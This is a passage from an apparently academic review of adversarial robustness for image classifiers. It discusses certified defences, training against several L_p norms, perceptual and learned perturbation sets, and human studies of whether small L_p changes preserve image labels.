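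Each certificate guarantees that no small change to the submitted picture would alter its label, and Ghiasi and colleagues accept that this is technically correct. Their attack falls outside the defences' threat model, so it doesn't break them under Carlini and colleagues' rule. But it does show that a certificate is poor evidence that a particular label is right, because the system can't tell how much an attacker has already changed the picture it receives.

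Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, note that a classifier that gives every input the same label could certify all its answers and still be useless. They worry that the word "guarantee" will lead companies to neglect other protections, and that certificates may end up as "security theater". Publishing the certified radius can also help an attacker, who then knows how far they must move the input. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) reports an attack that uses this information to reduce the median size of the change it needs by more than 10%.

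One answer is that partial protection is still better than none. Cullen and colleagues agree, but expect misunderstanding of certificates to outweigh the benefit. That is a prediction about how people will behave, and they offer no evidence from companies that use certificates. Their advice to state which changes a certificate covers and to show the certificate only to trusted users would address much of this concern.

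### Scores and radii in 2026

Certified models have improved quickly. Among methods that bound the Lipschitz constant, the best recent results for L_2 changes come from LipNeXt, a family of networks with a constant of 1 and up to two billion parameters. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, report these scores for their largest models:

| Dataset | Certified L_2 radius | Accuracy on unaltered images | Verified robust accuracy |
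|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 (0.14) | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 108/255 (0.42) | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 36/255 (0.14) | 63.6% | 55.2% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 (0.14) | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Two 2021 models in the same comparison scored 61.4% and 62.6% at the smallest radius on CIFAR-10. Part of the gain comes from synthetic training images. Without them, LipNeXt's best score is 73.2%.

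Mangal and colleagues had predicted such progress. They cite a proof that, if different classes are far enough apart, some function is perfectly accurate, robust and easy to certify with a Lipschitz bound. The proof doesn't show that training can find such a function. LipNeXt comes within about two points of an ordinary model's accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, but its best accuracy on ImageNet is 57.0%, far below the 88.6% of the conventional classifier used in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025).

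The certified radii are also small. Within an L_2 radius of 36/255, an attacker can change one value in a CIFAR-10 image by 36 of 255 brightness levels, or all 3,072 values by about two-thirds of a level each. The usual L_infinity budget allows 8 levels for every value, about twelve times as much. The 81.7% is therefore not comparable with the 73.71% on RobustBench, which covers a much larger set of changes. The red tint that leaves a truck recognisable has an L_2 size of 9.6, or 68 times the certified radius.

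Certification at the full L_infinity budget is harder, as the provable CIFAR-10 score of 32.24% given earlier suggests. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls Lipschitz-based methods the undisputed leaders on that benchmark.

Cullen and colleagues note that smoothing often certifies larger radii than Lipschitz-based methods. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), an MNIST classifier reaches 92.0% certified accuracy at an L_2 radius of 1.25, just under the limit of 1.41 set by the closest 4 and 9. Tests on ImageNet are small because certification takes so much computation. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* used 250 images, and even if these were a simple random sample, Hoeffding's inequality would allow an error of nearly eight percentage points at 95% confidence.

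Finally, the proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a published certifier that rounded the Lipschitz bound of a network with tiny weights down to zero. Since the certified radius is the lead divided by that bound, the program could then certify almost anything. Brau and colleagues mention another demonstration from the same work, in which flawed code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58 although attacks succeeded within that distance. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) had already warned of such rounding errors. These flaws are in the code, and a certifier that uses exact fractions avoids rounding the bound to zero.

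### Benefits that need no attacker

Third, Mangal and colleagues claim that L_p robustness is also worth having because it makes transfer learning (reusing a trained network for a new task) easier, makes predictions easier to interpret, and helps networks handle unfamiliar data. They cite other papers for each benefit and run no experiments of their own. Most of these benefits apply to robust training in general, so they would justify training on slightly changed inputs even without certificates.

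*Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes* (McNeal and Ratan Murty, 2025) tests whether robust networks are better models of the brain. The study fitted the internal features of various image networks to activity in brain areas that respond to faces, bodies and places, using scans of four people who each viewed the same 1,000 photographs. Standard and adversarially trained networks predicted this activity about equally well.

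They then altered the photographs to shift the predicted response as far as possible, limiting each change to an L_2 distance of 5, which a pilot test had suggested people could not see. With a standard network, a change this small to a picture of a face could push the predicted response of the face area far outside its normal range. Predictions from the adversarially trained networks moved much less. Changes designed on those networks also affected other models more consistently and altered the pictures in ways that were meaningful to people.

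Adversarial training optimizes for stability under small changes, so the smaller shifts are partly built in. The transfer between models is more informative, because the training did not optimize for it. But the scans recorded responses only to the original photographs, and McNeal and Ratan Murty say that the effect of such targeted noise on real brain activity is unknown. If the face area reacts strongly to some of these invisible changes, the standard networks might be the better model.

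## The case for many measurable attack types

Some researchers try to satisfy both the critics and the defenders of the L_p ball. They keep exact rules that a computer can check, but write a separate set for each of many kinds of change, and withhold some of these sets from whoever trains the model. Whether this works depends mostly on whether a model that has learned to resist one kind of change also resists others.

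### Holding some attacks back

Gilmer and colleagues suggest collecting families of transformations that people accept as content-preserving, leaving one or more of them out of training, and testing the model on those. Researchers can do this without waiting for a formal definition of content. For example, a developer could train on rotations and hue shifts, then measure accuracy on images with stray lines like the ones that fooled the robust MNIST model. The lines stand in for future attacks.

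CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to tell people from programs, show why some types of attack should be kept out of training and saved for testing. Networks trained on the distorted text in CAPTCHAs can read it better than people do, but we would learn little about how they handle new distortions by testing them on the same ones.

Gilmer and colleagues would start with random transformations instead of searching for the worst one. Anyone can measure the error rate on a fixed set of random lines and get the same answer, and a stronger search can't change it later. They concede that random changes usually do less damage than optimised ones, so passing such a test is necessary but not sufficient for robustness.

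Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, also hold attacks back, but let the attacker optimise them with full access to the model. They cite online advertisers, who alter the pixels of their ads to get past ad blockers trained on the previous generation of ads. Their score is:

unforeseen accuracy = average of the model's robust accuracy over all held-out attacks

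### Training against several norms at once

The most cautious step beyond a single L_p ball is to use several. An L_infinity attack changes every pixel value a little, while an L_1 attack, which is limited only by the total size of the changes, can change a few values a lot. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) run one attack of each type on every training image. Suppose the L_infinity, L_2 and L_1 attacks produce losses of 1.2, 2.0 and 0.7. Under the "max" strategy, the model trains only on the L_2 image, which has the highest loss. Under "avg", it trains on all three, with an average loss of 1.3. With either strategy, the compute needed to find attacks grows in proportion to the number of attack types.

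Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, point out that each of these attacks ignores what the others have found. Their method, multi steepest descent, combines them into one search:

1. Start with no change to the image.
2. From the current change, take one step for each norm. The L_infinity step moves every pixel value by the same amount, the L_2 step follows the gradient, and the L_1 step moves only the few values with the largest gradients.
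3. Project each result back into the ball for its own norm.
4. Keep the result with the highest loss and repeat from there.

The model then trains on the image produced by the last step. On CIFAR-10, with radii of 0.03 for L_infinity, 0.5 for L_2 and 12 for L_1, this gave 47.0% accuracy against an attacker who can choose the best of the three attack types for each image. The "avg" strategy gave 40.6% and "max" gave 34.9%. A model trained only against L_infinity attacks had 50.7% accuracy against them, but 16.0% against L_1 attacks.

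Tramèr and Boneh prove that in some problems no model can resist two types of change at once. Their artificial task resembles the two-class problem described earlier, with one strong feature that usually equals the label (+1 or −1) and many weak ones. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features that average 0.02 when the label is +1, and so sum to about 200. An L_infinity attacker with a budget of 0.04 can lower every weak feature by 0.04, taking the sum from 200 to −200, but can barely move the strong feature. An L_1 attacker with a budget of 2 can flip the strong feature from +1 to −1, but can change the sum of the weak ones by at most 2. A model therefore fails against L_1 if it relies on the strong feature and against L_infinity if it relies on the weak ones. They show that no classifier can have an average error below 50% across the two attacks. They also prove a nearly identical result for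 L_infinity noise and rotation, where the rotation can hide the strong feature among the weak ones.

The loss is smaller on real images. In the paper's experiments, models trained to resist several types of change were usually 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate under attack than models trained against each type alone. The best CIFAR-10 model trained against both L_infinity noise and rotation scored 65.7% when the attacker could pick either, but 56.0% when the attacker could combine smaller amounts of both. On MNIST, the same kind of mixture reduced accuracy from 83.8% to 62.6%.

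They also found that training against several norms can make a model seem more robust than it is. Their MNIST networks learned to ignore any pixel value below a threshold, which is a good defence against L_infinity noise because most of an MNIST image is black. An L_1 attacker can push a few pixels past the threshold, but a gradient search can't find these changes because the gradient below the threshold is zero. Attacks that don't use gradients cut accuracy to about 50%.

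Later methods save computation by fine-tuning an existing model and training it more often on the attacks it handles worst. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) notes that these methods still need a lot of computation when there are many attack types.

### A distance computed from a network

A second approach replaces the list of norms with one distance that treats different kinds of change alike. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, use LPIPS, an existing learned perceptual distance. It compares the internal activations of an image network on two pictures. At each position in each layer, the network outputs a list of numbers, one per channel. The calculation scales this list to length 1, then divides the whole layer by the square root of its width times its height. If φ(x) stands for all the resulting numbers,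 the distance is:

d(x₁, x₂) = L_2 length of φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)

In a layer with two positions and two channels, one picture might have activations (3, 4) and (1, 0), which scale to (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0). Another might have (4, 3) and (2, 0), which scale to (0.8, 0.6) and (1, 0). The difference between the scaled activations has length 0.28, and dividing by the square root of 2 gives a distance of 0.2. The second position adds nothing to the distance because doubling its activations doesn't change their scaled values.

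To check the distance against human judgement, Laidlaw and colleagues showed people pairs of pictures for one second each and asked whether the two pictures were the same. Across seven kinds of attack at three strengths, the average distance correlated closely with how often people noticed a change (r = 0.94, using the AlexNet network). But this correlation is between averages for groups of attacked images, so the distance could still be badly wrong for an individual image.

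Perceptual adversarial training puts this distance into the usual min-max problem:

minimise, over the model's weights, the average of: maximum loss(f(x′), y) over all x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε

For each batch of images, the training loop works as follows:

1. The attack takes gradient steps that increase the classifier's error, minus a penalty. The penalty is zero while d is at most ε and grows in proportion to any excess.
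2. The trainer takes the attacked images as they are. Some may lie slightly outside the bound, because projecting every one of them back would take too much computation.
3. The trainer adjusts the classifier's weights to reduce the loss on these images.

The learned distance can come from a fixed network such as AlexNet or from the classifier itself, in which case it changes during training. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that a moderate bound on this distance covers both warping and recolouring, because the two attacks have similar learned distances when they are about equally noticeable. The attacks' L_p sizes can still be very different, so an L_p ball that includes both has to be huge.

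The method aims only at changes that people can't see, so a bright green face would fall outside it, as would a conspicuous sticker.

### Learning the permitted changes from examples

Some changes, such as moving the lamp in a room, are easy to photograph but hard to write down as a formula. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, learn such changes from pairs of pictures, where one is an altered version of the other:

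1. An encoder network looks at both pictures and compresses the difference between them into a short list of numbers, z.
2. A generator network, g, receives z and the original picture, and tries to reproduce the altered one.
3. A third network looks only at the original and predicts which values of z are likely. Training rewards accurate reproductions and penalises the encoder for departing from these predictions.
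4. After training, the researchers discard the encoder and let the attacker choose z within a limit.

If we measure z relative to the predicted values, the permitted set is:

S(x) = all pictures g(z, x) with L_2 length of z at most ε

This set is again an L_2 ball, but its coordinates describe lighting instead of pixel values. Projected gradient descent and adversarial training therefore work on it with little change. Wong and Kolter prove that if training goes well enough, the set contains a close approximation of each real altered picture. They used the method on photographs of rooms under different lighting, and trained a scene-labeling network to resist the worst lighting in the set.

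Randomised smoothing could also certify this network, since it can add its noise to z instead of to the pixels. The certificate would then cover every lighting change the generator can make within a stated radius.

When an edit has only one parameter, a certificate can be even simpler. The 31 angles in Engstrom and colleagues' grid are 2 degrees apart, so testing them doesn't prove that the model is right at an angle of 3.5 degrees. But every angle in the range is within one degree of a tested angle. If we can prove that rotating by up to one degree never reduces the right label's lead over its rivals by more than 0.05, then a lead above 0.05 at all 31 grid points proves that the model is right at every angle in the range. Proving such a bound for a deep network is hard, and the grid quickly becomes too large to test as parameters are added. Ten parameters with 31 settings each make about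 800 trillion combinations.

### Does robustness carry over?

The table below gives accuracy under attacks the models did not train on. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Training budgets differ between studies, so the fairest comparisons are within a row.

| Held-out attack | Images | Tested by | Ordinary model | L_infinity-trained | L_2-trained | Perceptually trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
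| Rotation and shift | CIFAR-10 | Tramèr and Boneh | 5.9% | about 9% | – | – |
| Smooth warping | CIFAR-10 | Laidlaw and colleagues | 0.0% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 64.5% |
| Recolouring | CIFAR-10 | Laidlaw and colleagues | 0.4% | 54.5% | 53.5% | 67.5% |
| Smooth warping | ImageNet-100 | Laidlaw and colleagues | 0.0% | 4.6% | 22.8% | 51.3% |
| Recolouring | ImageNet-100 | Laidlaw and colleagues | 2.4% | 37.5% | 31.2% | 45.1% |
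| Changes to JPEG data | ImageNet-100 | Laidlaw and colleagues | 0.0% | 10.8% | 56.6% | 53.0% |
| Average of eight attacks | ImageNet-100 | Kaufmann and colleagues | 3.2% | 17.5% | 25.0% | 26.2% |
| Average of eight attacks | ImageNet | Kaufmann and colleagues | 1.6% | 10.0% | 13.9% | – |

L_p training helps a lot against mild recolouring, which changes each pixel value only moderately and leaves everything in place, but much less against attacks that move pixels. The L_infinity-trained model in the first row had 71.0% accuracy against the noise it trained on, but almost none of that robustness carried over to rotation. Tramèr and Boneh also cite cases from Engstrom and colleagues in which L_infinity training made models more vulnerable to rotation.

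Robustness to content-preserving attacks doesn't carry over well to L_p attacks either. A CIFAR-10 model trained on rotations scored about 83% against rotations and 0.0% against L_infinity noise. In tests by Laidlaw and colleagues, a model trained on warping scored 53.9% against warping, 5.1% against recolouring and 0.1% against L_infinity noise. A model trained on recolouring scored 65.0% against recolouring, 0.0% against warping and 8.5% against L_infinity noise. Replacing the L_p ball with a single content-preserving attack would therefore still produce only narrow robustness.

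The last two rows come from ImageNet-UA and its ImageNet-100 version. Kaufmann and colleagues wrote 19 attacks for the benchmark, 18 of them new, and chose eight for the main score. Four of the eight overlay wood-grain rings, snow, coloured polygons or striped noise. The others shift coloured bars, pixelate parts of the picture, warp it, or alter its JPEG data. Each attack has adjustable parameters confined to an L_p ball, so projected gradient descent can optimise them. By majority vote, human raters still labelled 91.2% of the attacked pictures correctly, compared with 95.4% of clean ones, though accuracy fell to 80.2% for the coloured-bar attack.

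L_infinity training helped much more against some attacks than others. With a budget of 8/255, it raised the accuracy of ResNet-50, a common image network, from 6.3% to 23.9% against wood-grain rings and from 0.1% to 15.6% against snow, but only from 0.9% to 1.2% against striped noise and from 0.0% to 0.7% against polygons.

Newer and larger models can do well on this benchmark without any adversarial training:

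| ImageNet model | Clean images | L_infinity attack, 4/255 | Average of eight attacks | Worst of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50, L_infinity-trained (8/255) | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% | 0.7% |
| ResNet-50, L_2-trained | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% | 0.3% |
| ViT-base, L_infinity-trained (4/255) | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% | 8.1% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, ordinary | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% | 0.0% |
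| DINOv2 ViT-large, ordinary | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% | 14.2% |

DINOv2, which learned from a very large set of unlabelled images, has the best average, but its lead may not be real. A stronger attack reduced its accuracy against L_infinity changes from 15.3% to 0.0%, and its score on the eight attacks comes from the same basic search method that produced the 15.3%. ConvNeXt-V2-large has no robustness inside the L_p ball, yet its average is nearly twice that of the L_infinity-trained ResNet-50. So a model can fail completely inside the ball and still do better outside it than one trained for the ball, although these two models also differ in size and training data.

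L_p training lowers accuracy when the attack settings are random rather than optimised. With random settings for the same eight attacks, the ordinary ResNet-50 scored 55.2%, the L_2-trained one 43.2% and the L_infinity-trained one 40.6%. Most of this gap comes from lower clean accuracy, since each model kept between 72% and 77% of its accuracy on clean images. The L_p-trained models also did worse on a standard set of random corruptions, contrary to the 2019 finding that training against small attacks helps with them. The benefit evidently depends on the dataset, the corruptions or the training budget.

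Switching from random to optimised tests therefore reverses the ranking. The random transformations that Gilmer and colleagues propose starting with would favour the ordinary ResNet-50, while Kaufmann and colleagues' optimised attacks favour the L_p-trained ResNet-50s. Optimised attacks also lose most of their effect when the attacker can't see the model. Images optimised against a ResNet-50 reduced a small ConvNeXt-V2 model's accuracy to 67.7%, compared with 74.7% for random settings and 12.2% for attacks optimised directly against it.

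Perceptual training carries over to other attacks best in its own designers' tests. On ImageNet-100, it gave 32.5% accuracy against an attacker who could choose among five held-out attacks for each picture, while L_2 training gave 12.3%. On a similar CIFAR-10 test with four attacks, the version that used AlexNet scored 27.8%, while a model trained on all four with the "max" strategy scored 21.4%. But the AlexNet version had lower clean accuracy, at 71.6% compared with 84.0% for the "max" model. The version that used the classifier's own activations had 82.4% clean accuracy. It scored 21.9% against the attacks, about the same as the "max" model, and took a quarter of the time to train.

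Perceptual training's advantage over L_2 training nearly disappears on attacks that other researchers chose. In its designers' ImageNet-100 tests, perceptual training averaged 46.4% on held-out attacks, against 31.5% for L_2 training. On Kaufmann and colleagues' eight attacks, the scores were 26.2% and 25.0%. The two comparisons used different L_2 models, and Kaufmann and colleagues had picked the best of several, so part of the original lead may have come from a weak baseline.

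Training on a wider variety of changes seems to help with new ones. On the CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark, a method that trains on noise learned from several norms scored 51.1%, compared with 39.8% for L_infinity training. Adding PixMix, which blends training pictures with fractals and similar patterns, raised another L_infinity-trained model from 41.4% to 47.4%, though PixMix alone scored 15.0%. More data can help as much, since ordinary L_infinity training reached 51.5% with 50 million synthetic images.

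Tests from 2025 are broader in some ways but contain fewer content-preserving attacks. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) evaluates L_infinity-trained models on 23 types of perturbation across six datasets. Twelve of these are optimised attacks, all with L_1, L_2 or L_infinity limits. *Generalist++* (2025) combines several separately trained learners into one model and reports better accuracy on unseen random corruptions than other adversarially trained models. Neither evaluation tests whether robustness carries over to optimised rotations or recolourings.

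### How a list of attacks can mislead

Holding attacks back only works if they are new to the model. Kaufmann and colleagues forbid training on the eight main attacks but let developers tune their defences on the other eleven, some of which are similar to the main ones. For example, one of the eleven twists the picture into small whirlpools and another adds fog, while the main eight include a smooth warp and snow. A developer could therefore follow the rules and still tune a defence to attacks that closely resemble those in the test. All 19 attacks are also public, so later designers can adjust their methods until the score rises, even if they never train on the attacks.

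An average also makes a model look safer than it is, because a real attacker can use whichever attack works. The L_infinity-trained ViT-base averages 25.8% across the eight attacks but only 8.1% against polygons, so its accuracy is at most 8.1% against an attacker who can choose among them. Even the worst of the eight scores may be too optimistic, because an attacker can also combine attacks, as Tramèr and Boneh did with noise and rotation.

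The attacks that are easy to program may not be the ones that matter. None of the 19 attacks changes an object's pose, the camera's viewpoint or the whole background. Kaufmann and colleagues avoided image generators because their output is hard to bound, which rules out the diffusion attacks described earlier. They chose the eight attacks for variety and effectiveness, not because anyone had seen an attacker use them. A pirate who films a television screen might use none of them. Researchers could bring the list closer to the critics' original concern by drawing it from attacks on real systems, as Gilmer and colleagues recommend.

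A learned distance avoids the need for a list of attack types, but it inherits the flaws of the network that computes it, as the circularity objection predicts. Laidlaw and colleagues' strongest attack, which searches within the learned distance, reduced their best models to 9.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 2.4% on ImageNet-100. Those models had been trained against a faster version of the same attack, so perceptual training has not achieved robustness even to attacks within the learned distance it uses.

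Learned perturbation sets have a similar weakness, because a certificate covers only what the generator can produce. For the lighting photographs, Wong and Kolter report that the closest picture in the set differs from the real one by 0.006. If this is a mean squared error, a typical pixel value is off by about 0.08, or 20/255, which puts the real photograph outside the certified set by more than twice the usual L_infinity budget. To guarantee anything about an actual room, a lighting certificate would also need to cover pixel changes of that size.

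## Does a small L_p ball preserve content?

Adversarial training, leaderboard scores and certificates all use the original picture's label for every picture in the ball. Goodfellow recommended small balls because copying the label is safe if the change is small enough. Since 2018, several groups have tested whether it is safe at the radii researchers use by showing people altered pictures. People often read an altered handwritten digit as a different digit. The usual radius is much smaller for CIFAR-10 photographs, and people still give most of the altered photographs, but not all, their original label.

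### Two labels in one ball

Suppose a small change, still inside the L_p ball, makes people read a handwritten 3 as a 5. No model can then classify both images correctly and pass a robustness test on that ball. To pass, the model must give both images the same label, so if it labels the original a 3, it mislabels the changed image. If it correctly labels the changed image a 5, it fails the test because its label changed inside the ball.

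Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, study attacks that exploit this. With f for the model's prediction and o for the label people give, an invariance attack on a correctly classified image x looks for an x′ within distance ε such that:

f(x′) = f(x), but o(x′) ≠ o(x)

People must still see a valid digit in x′, so a meaningless scribble doesn't count. Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that gives x a new valid label. A model that is robust at x for a radius larger than ε*(x) must make this kind of error, because it keeps its answer for x even when the valid label has changed. A model trained for a smaller radius can avoid the error, but may still change its answer after changes larger than ε*(x) that preserve the digit.

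No single L_p radius can include every harmless change and exclude every change of label, because some changes of label are no larger than harmless ones. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple in an ImageNet photograph, and the change had an L_2 size of 19, the same as random noise that people can't see. They also prove that a distance that always ranked harmless changes below changes of label would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier. With such a distance, one labelled picture of each class would be enough to classify every new picture by its nearest match.

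### Turning an 8 into a 3

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) starts with a model that rounds every pixel to black or white before classifying a digit. Nearly all MNIST pixels are close to black or white, so the rounding removes most changes smaller than 0.5. But an attacker can turn a 1 into a 4 by adding the missing strokes in dark grey. People see a 4, but the rounding erases the new strokes, so the model still receives a 1.

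The same team then built attacks that need no access to any model. One version changes as few pixels as possible:

1. Take a test digit, such as an 8, and all the training digits from other classes.
2. Rotate the training digits by up to 20 degrees, shift, shear and resize them, and find the version that differs from the 8 in the fewest pixels. Suppose it is a 3.
3. Mark the pixels where the two differ by more than 0.5, and group them into clusters.
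4. Copy different combinations of clusters from the 3 onto the 8, and keep the result that a generative network rates as the most plausible digit.

The successful results differed from the original in 26 of 784 pixels on average. The simpler L_infinity version moves each pixel towards its value in the other digit by at most 0.3 (0.4 in the 2020 paper). One researcher also edited 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.

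Forty people labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of the people who saw the digit agreed on a new label.

| Limit on the change | Success, automated | Success, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| L_infinity, 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| L_infinity, 0.4 | 37% | 88% |
| L_0, about 25 pixels | 55% | – |

Some of the automated figures may be too high. For the L_0 attack, Tramèr and colleagues report 55 digits with a new label, 34 with the old one and 18 without agreement, which adds up to 107 when there were only 100 digits. The text of the 2019 paper gives 48 instead of 55 for L_0, and 14 instead of 21 for L_infinity. The higher numbers may include digits whose new label won the most votes but less than 70% of them. Even if the rate is 14%, copying the original label would often be wrong.

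These results weaken Goodfellow's argument that an L_infinity ball of 0.3 is safe because the closest digits from different classes are 0.76 apart. That figure covers only digits in the dataset, which are centred, straightened and almost purely black and white. People can also read digits with grey strokes, and some of those are much closer to digits of another class. The same problem weakens the claim by Mangal and colleagues that accuracy and robustness need not conflict when classes are well separated, since they support it with distances between dataset images.

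Tramèr and colleagues then tested models on the digits whose label had changed. At 0.3, an undefended network matched the human label on 33% of them, and the adversarially trained model from Madry and colleagues matched it on none. The 0.3 comparison used only 21 digits, and in the 2019 paper the undefended network also scored 0%. At 0.4, the undefended network matched the human label on 51%, while Binary-ABS, a defence with a measured robust accuracy of 60% at that radius, matched it on 8%.

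The clearest case is a certified model with a proven accuracy of at least 87% at a radius of 0.4. Across all 100 automated attack images for that radius, the model gave the original label 96% of the time, but its label matched people's only 63% of the time. On the 50 hand-edited digits, its label matched people's 12% of the time. The proof is valid, but it relies on the assumption that the true label is constant in the ball, so "3" counts as the right answer for a picture that people read as a 5.

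Such models can still do well on ordinary test digits because the dataset contains shortcuts. For example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8 in MNIST, and changes of up to 0.4 don't remove this clue, but it probably isn't much use for recognising 8s in general. Training on rotated and shifted digits brought the models closer to human judgement, though models trained for large radii still did worse than an undefended model.

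### CIFAR-10 at the standard radius

An MNIST radius of 0.3 is nearly ten times the 8/255 that researchers use for CIFAR-10, so the results on digits don't settle the matter for photographs. Bartoldson and colleagues came to the question from a different direction. They wanted to explain the 90% ceiling on robust accuracy that their fitted curves predict. The curves have this form:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

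N is the number of model parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other symbols are constants fitted to the training runs. The runs covered eight model sizes, from 6 to 316 million parameters, and up to 100 million synthetic images. B and E also depend on how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, leaving only E. Even with perfect synthetic images, E was about 0.5, which corresponds to the 90% ceiling.

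To find out what might cause the remaining errors, three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled each of the 2,629 attacked test pictures that fooled the team's best model. The three people averaged about 64% accuracy, some 25 percentage points lower than on the unaltered versions of the same pictures. Assuming they would label the other 7,371 attacked pictures correctly, their average accuracy over the whole test set would be 90.46%, almost exactly the predicted ceiling.

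Bartoldson and colleagues call an attacked picture valid if at least two of the four labellers got it right, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 pictures were invalid, which is 28% of the pictures that fooled the model and about 7% of the test set. For 39% of the invalid pictures, most labellers chose the same wrong label as the model. The rest no longer showed any clear object.

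When the model gives a picture the same new label as most people do, it is hard to call the model wrong. Counting those answers as correct would raise its robust accuracy from 73.71% to about 76.5%. Bartoldson and colleagues instead propose removing all the invalid pictures, which raises the model's score to 79.49% and the estimated human score to 96.46%. The gap is about 17 points with or without the invalid pictures, so they help explain why a perfect score is out of reach, but not why the model does so much worse than people.

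The human figures are rough. Three people from the research team are a small and unusual sample, and they mislabelled about 11% of the unaltered pictures, so some thumbnails were hard to begin with. The close match with the predicted ceiling could be partly luck. We also can't estimate from this study how often the model makes the error that invariance attacks exploit, where people see a new object but the model keeps the old label, because people labelled only the pictures that had fooled the model.

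*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) later reported two similar cases from CIFAR-100, a version of the dataset with a hundred classes. A lecture audience looked at two pictures altered by at most 8/255 and chose from a short list of classes. Most took a house for a road and a sea for a mountain, as the model had. The short list may have made these mistakes more likely. The robustness of Fort's model is disputed, because *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found that its gradients mislead attackers, but that doesn't affect what the audience saw.

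### When small changes fool people

Whether a change of a given size fools people depends heavily on what it was designed to do. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) tested this with 399 people in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*. Some saw unaltered pictures, some saw pictures altered to fool only a model, and others saw pictures altered by about the same amount to fool both the model and people. The table gives the share of answers that matched the original label.

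| Pictures and size of change | Unaltered | Aimed at the model | Aimed at the model and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4% to 5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, L_2 of 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, L_infinity of 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

Sharif and colleagues conclude that a small L_p distance is not sufficient for two pictures to look alike. It isn't necessary either, since a slight rotation or shift barely changes how a picture looks but can produce a large L_p distance. But their L_infinity limit of 0.1 is about three times the standard 8/255, so the photograph results don't show what happens at the standard radius.

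Other experiments looked for weaker effects on human judgement. In the study by Elsayed and colleagues described earlier, noise designed for networks influenced people who saw each picture only briefly. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, found that subtle changes made to fool networks also affect people. Such an influence doesn't have to change the label, since someone may find a picture of a dog slightly more cat-like and still call it a dog.

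The effect can be much stronger if the attacker designs the change using a robust network. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, altered photographs from nine animal categories. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and then chose a category. Changes with an L_2 size of 30 had almost no effect when designed using an ordinary network, but changes of the same size designed using an adversarially trained network made people choose something other than the original category about 90% of the time. When the attack aimed for a specific wrong category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Varying the viewing time between 0.1 and 0.8 seconds made little difference.

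An L_2 change of size 30 is ten times the radius used to train that network and amounts to changing every pixel value by about 20/255, though it is small next to the typical distance of 130 between two ImageNet pictures. The usual ImageNet ball of 4/255 allows an L_2 change of at most about 6, so the experiment is weak evidence about that ball. It suggests, however, that labels become less reliable as models become more robust, because attacks on robust models tend to change what people see instead of mostly adding meaningless noise, as attacks on ordinary models do.

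Today's robust models still make many mistakes that people don't. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from random noise and generated pictures that a network assigned to a given class with more than 90% confidence. They then estimated the number of independent directions in which these pictures vary. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, it was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had lower numbers, but even the best networks' numbers were far above that of real photographs. A network with such a high number confidently assigns to the class a vast range of pictures that people would not put there. This fits the CIFAR-10 study, in which 72% of the pictures that fooled the model were still valid.

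### Choosing a smaller radius

Defenders of the L_p ball can answer that these failures call for a smaller epsilon rather than a different kind of attack. Sharif and colleagues concede that it may be impossible to fool people at limits lower than the ones they tested. The reply is logically sound, because robustness no longer conflicts with correct labels once the radius is below ε*(x) for every picture x.

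How much smaller the radius has to be depends on the dataset:

- On MNIST, 0.3 is too large. The two studies didn't test people at smaller radii, but at 0.1 an attacker could add only very faint strokes to a black background, so labels probably hold there.
- On CIFAR-10, 8/255 is slightly too large for testing the most robust models, and 0.1 is far too large. Bartoldson and colleagues didn't repeat their test at a smaller radius. The certified L_2 radii given earlier are far below the 6 that Sharif and colleagues tested.
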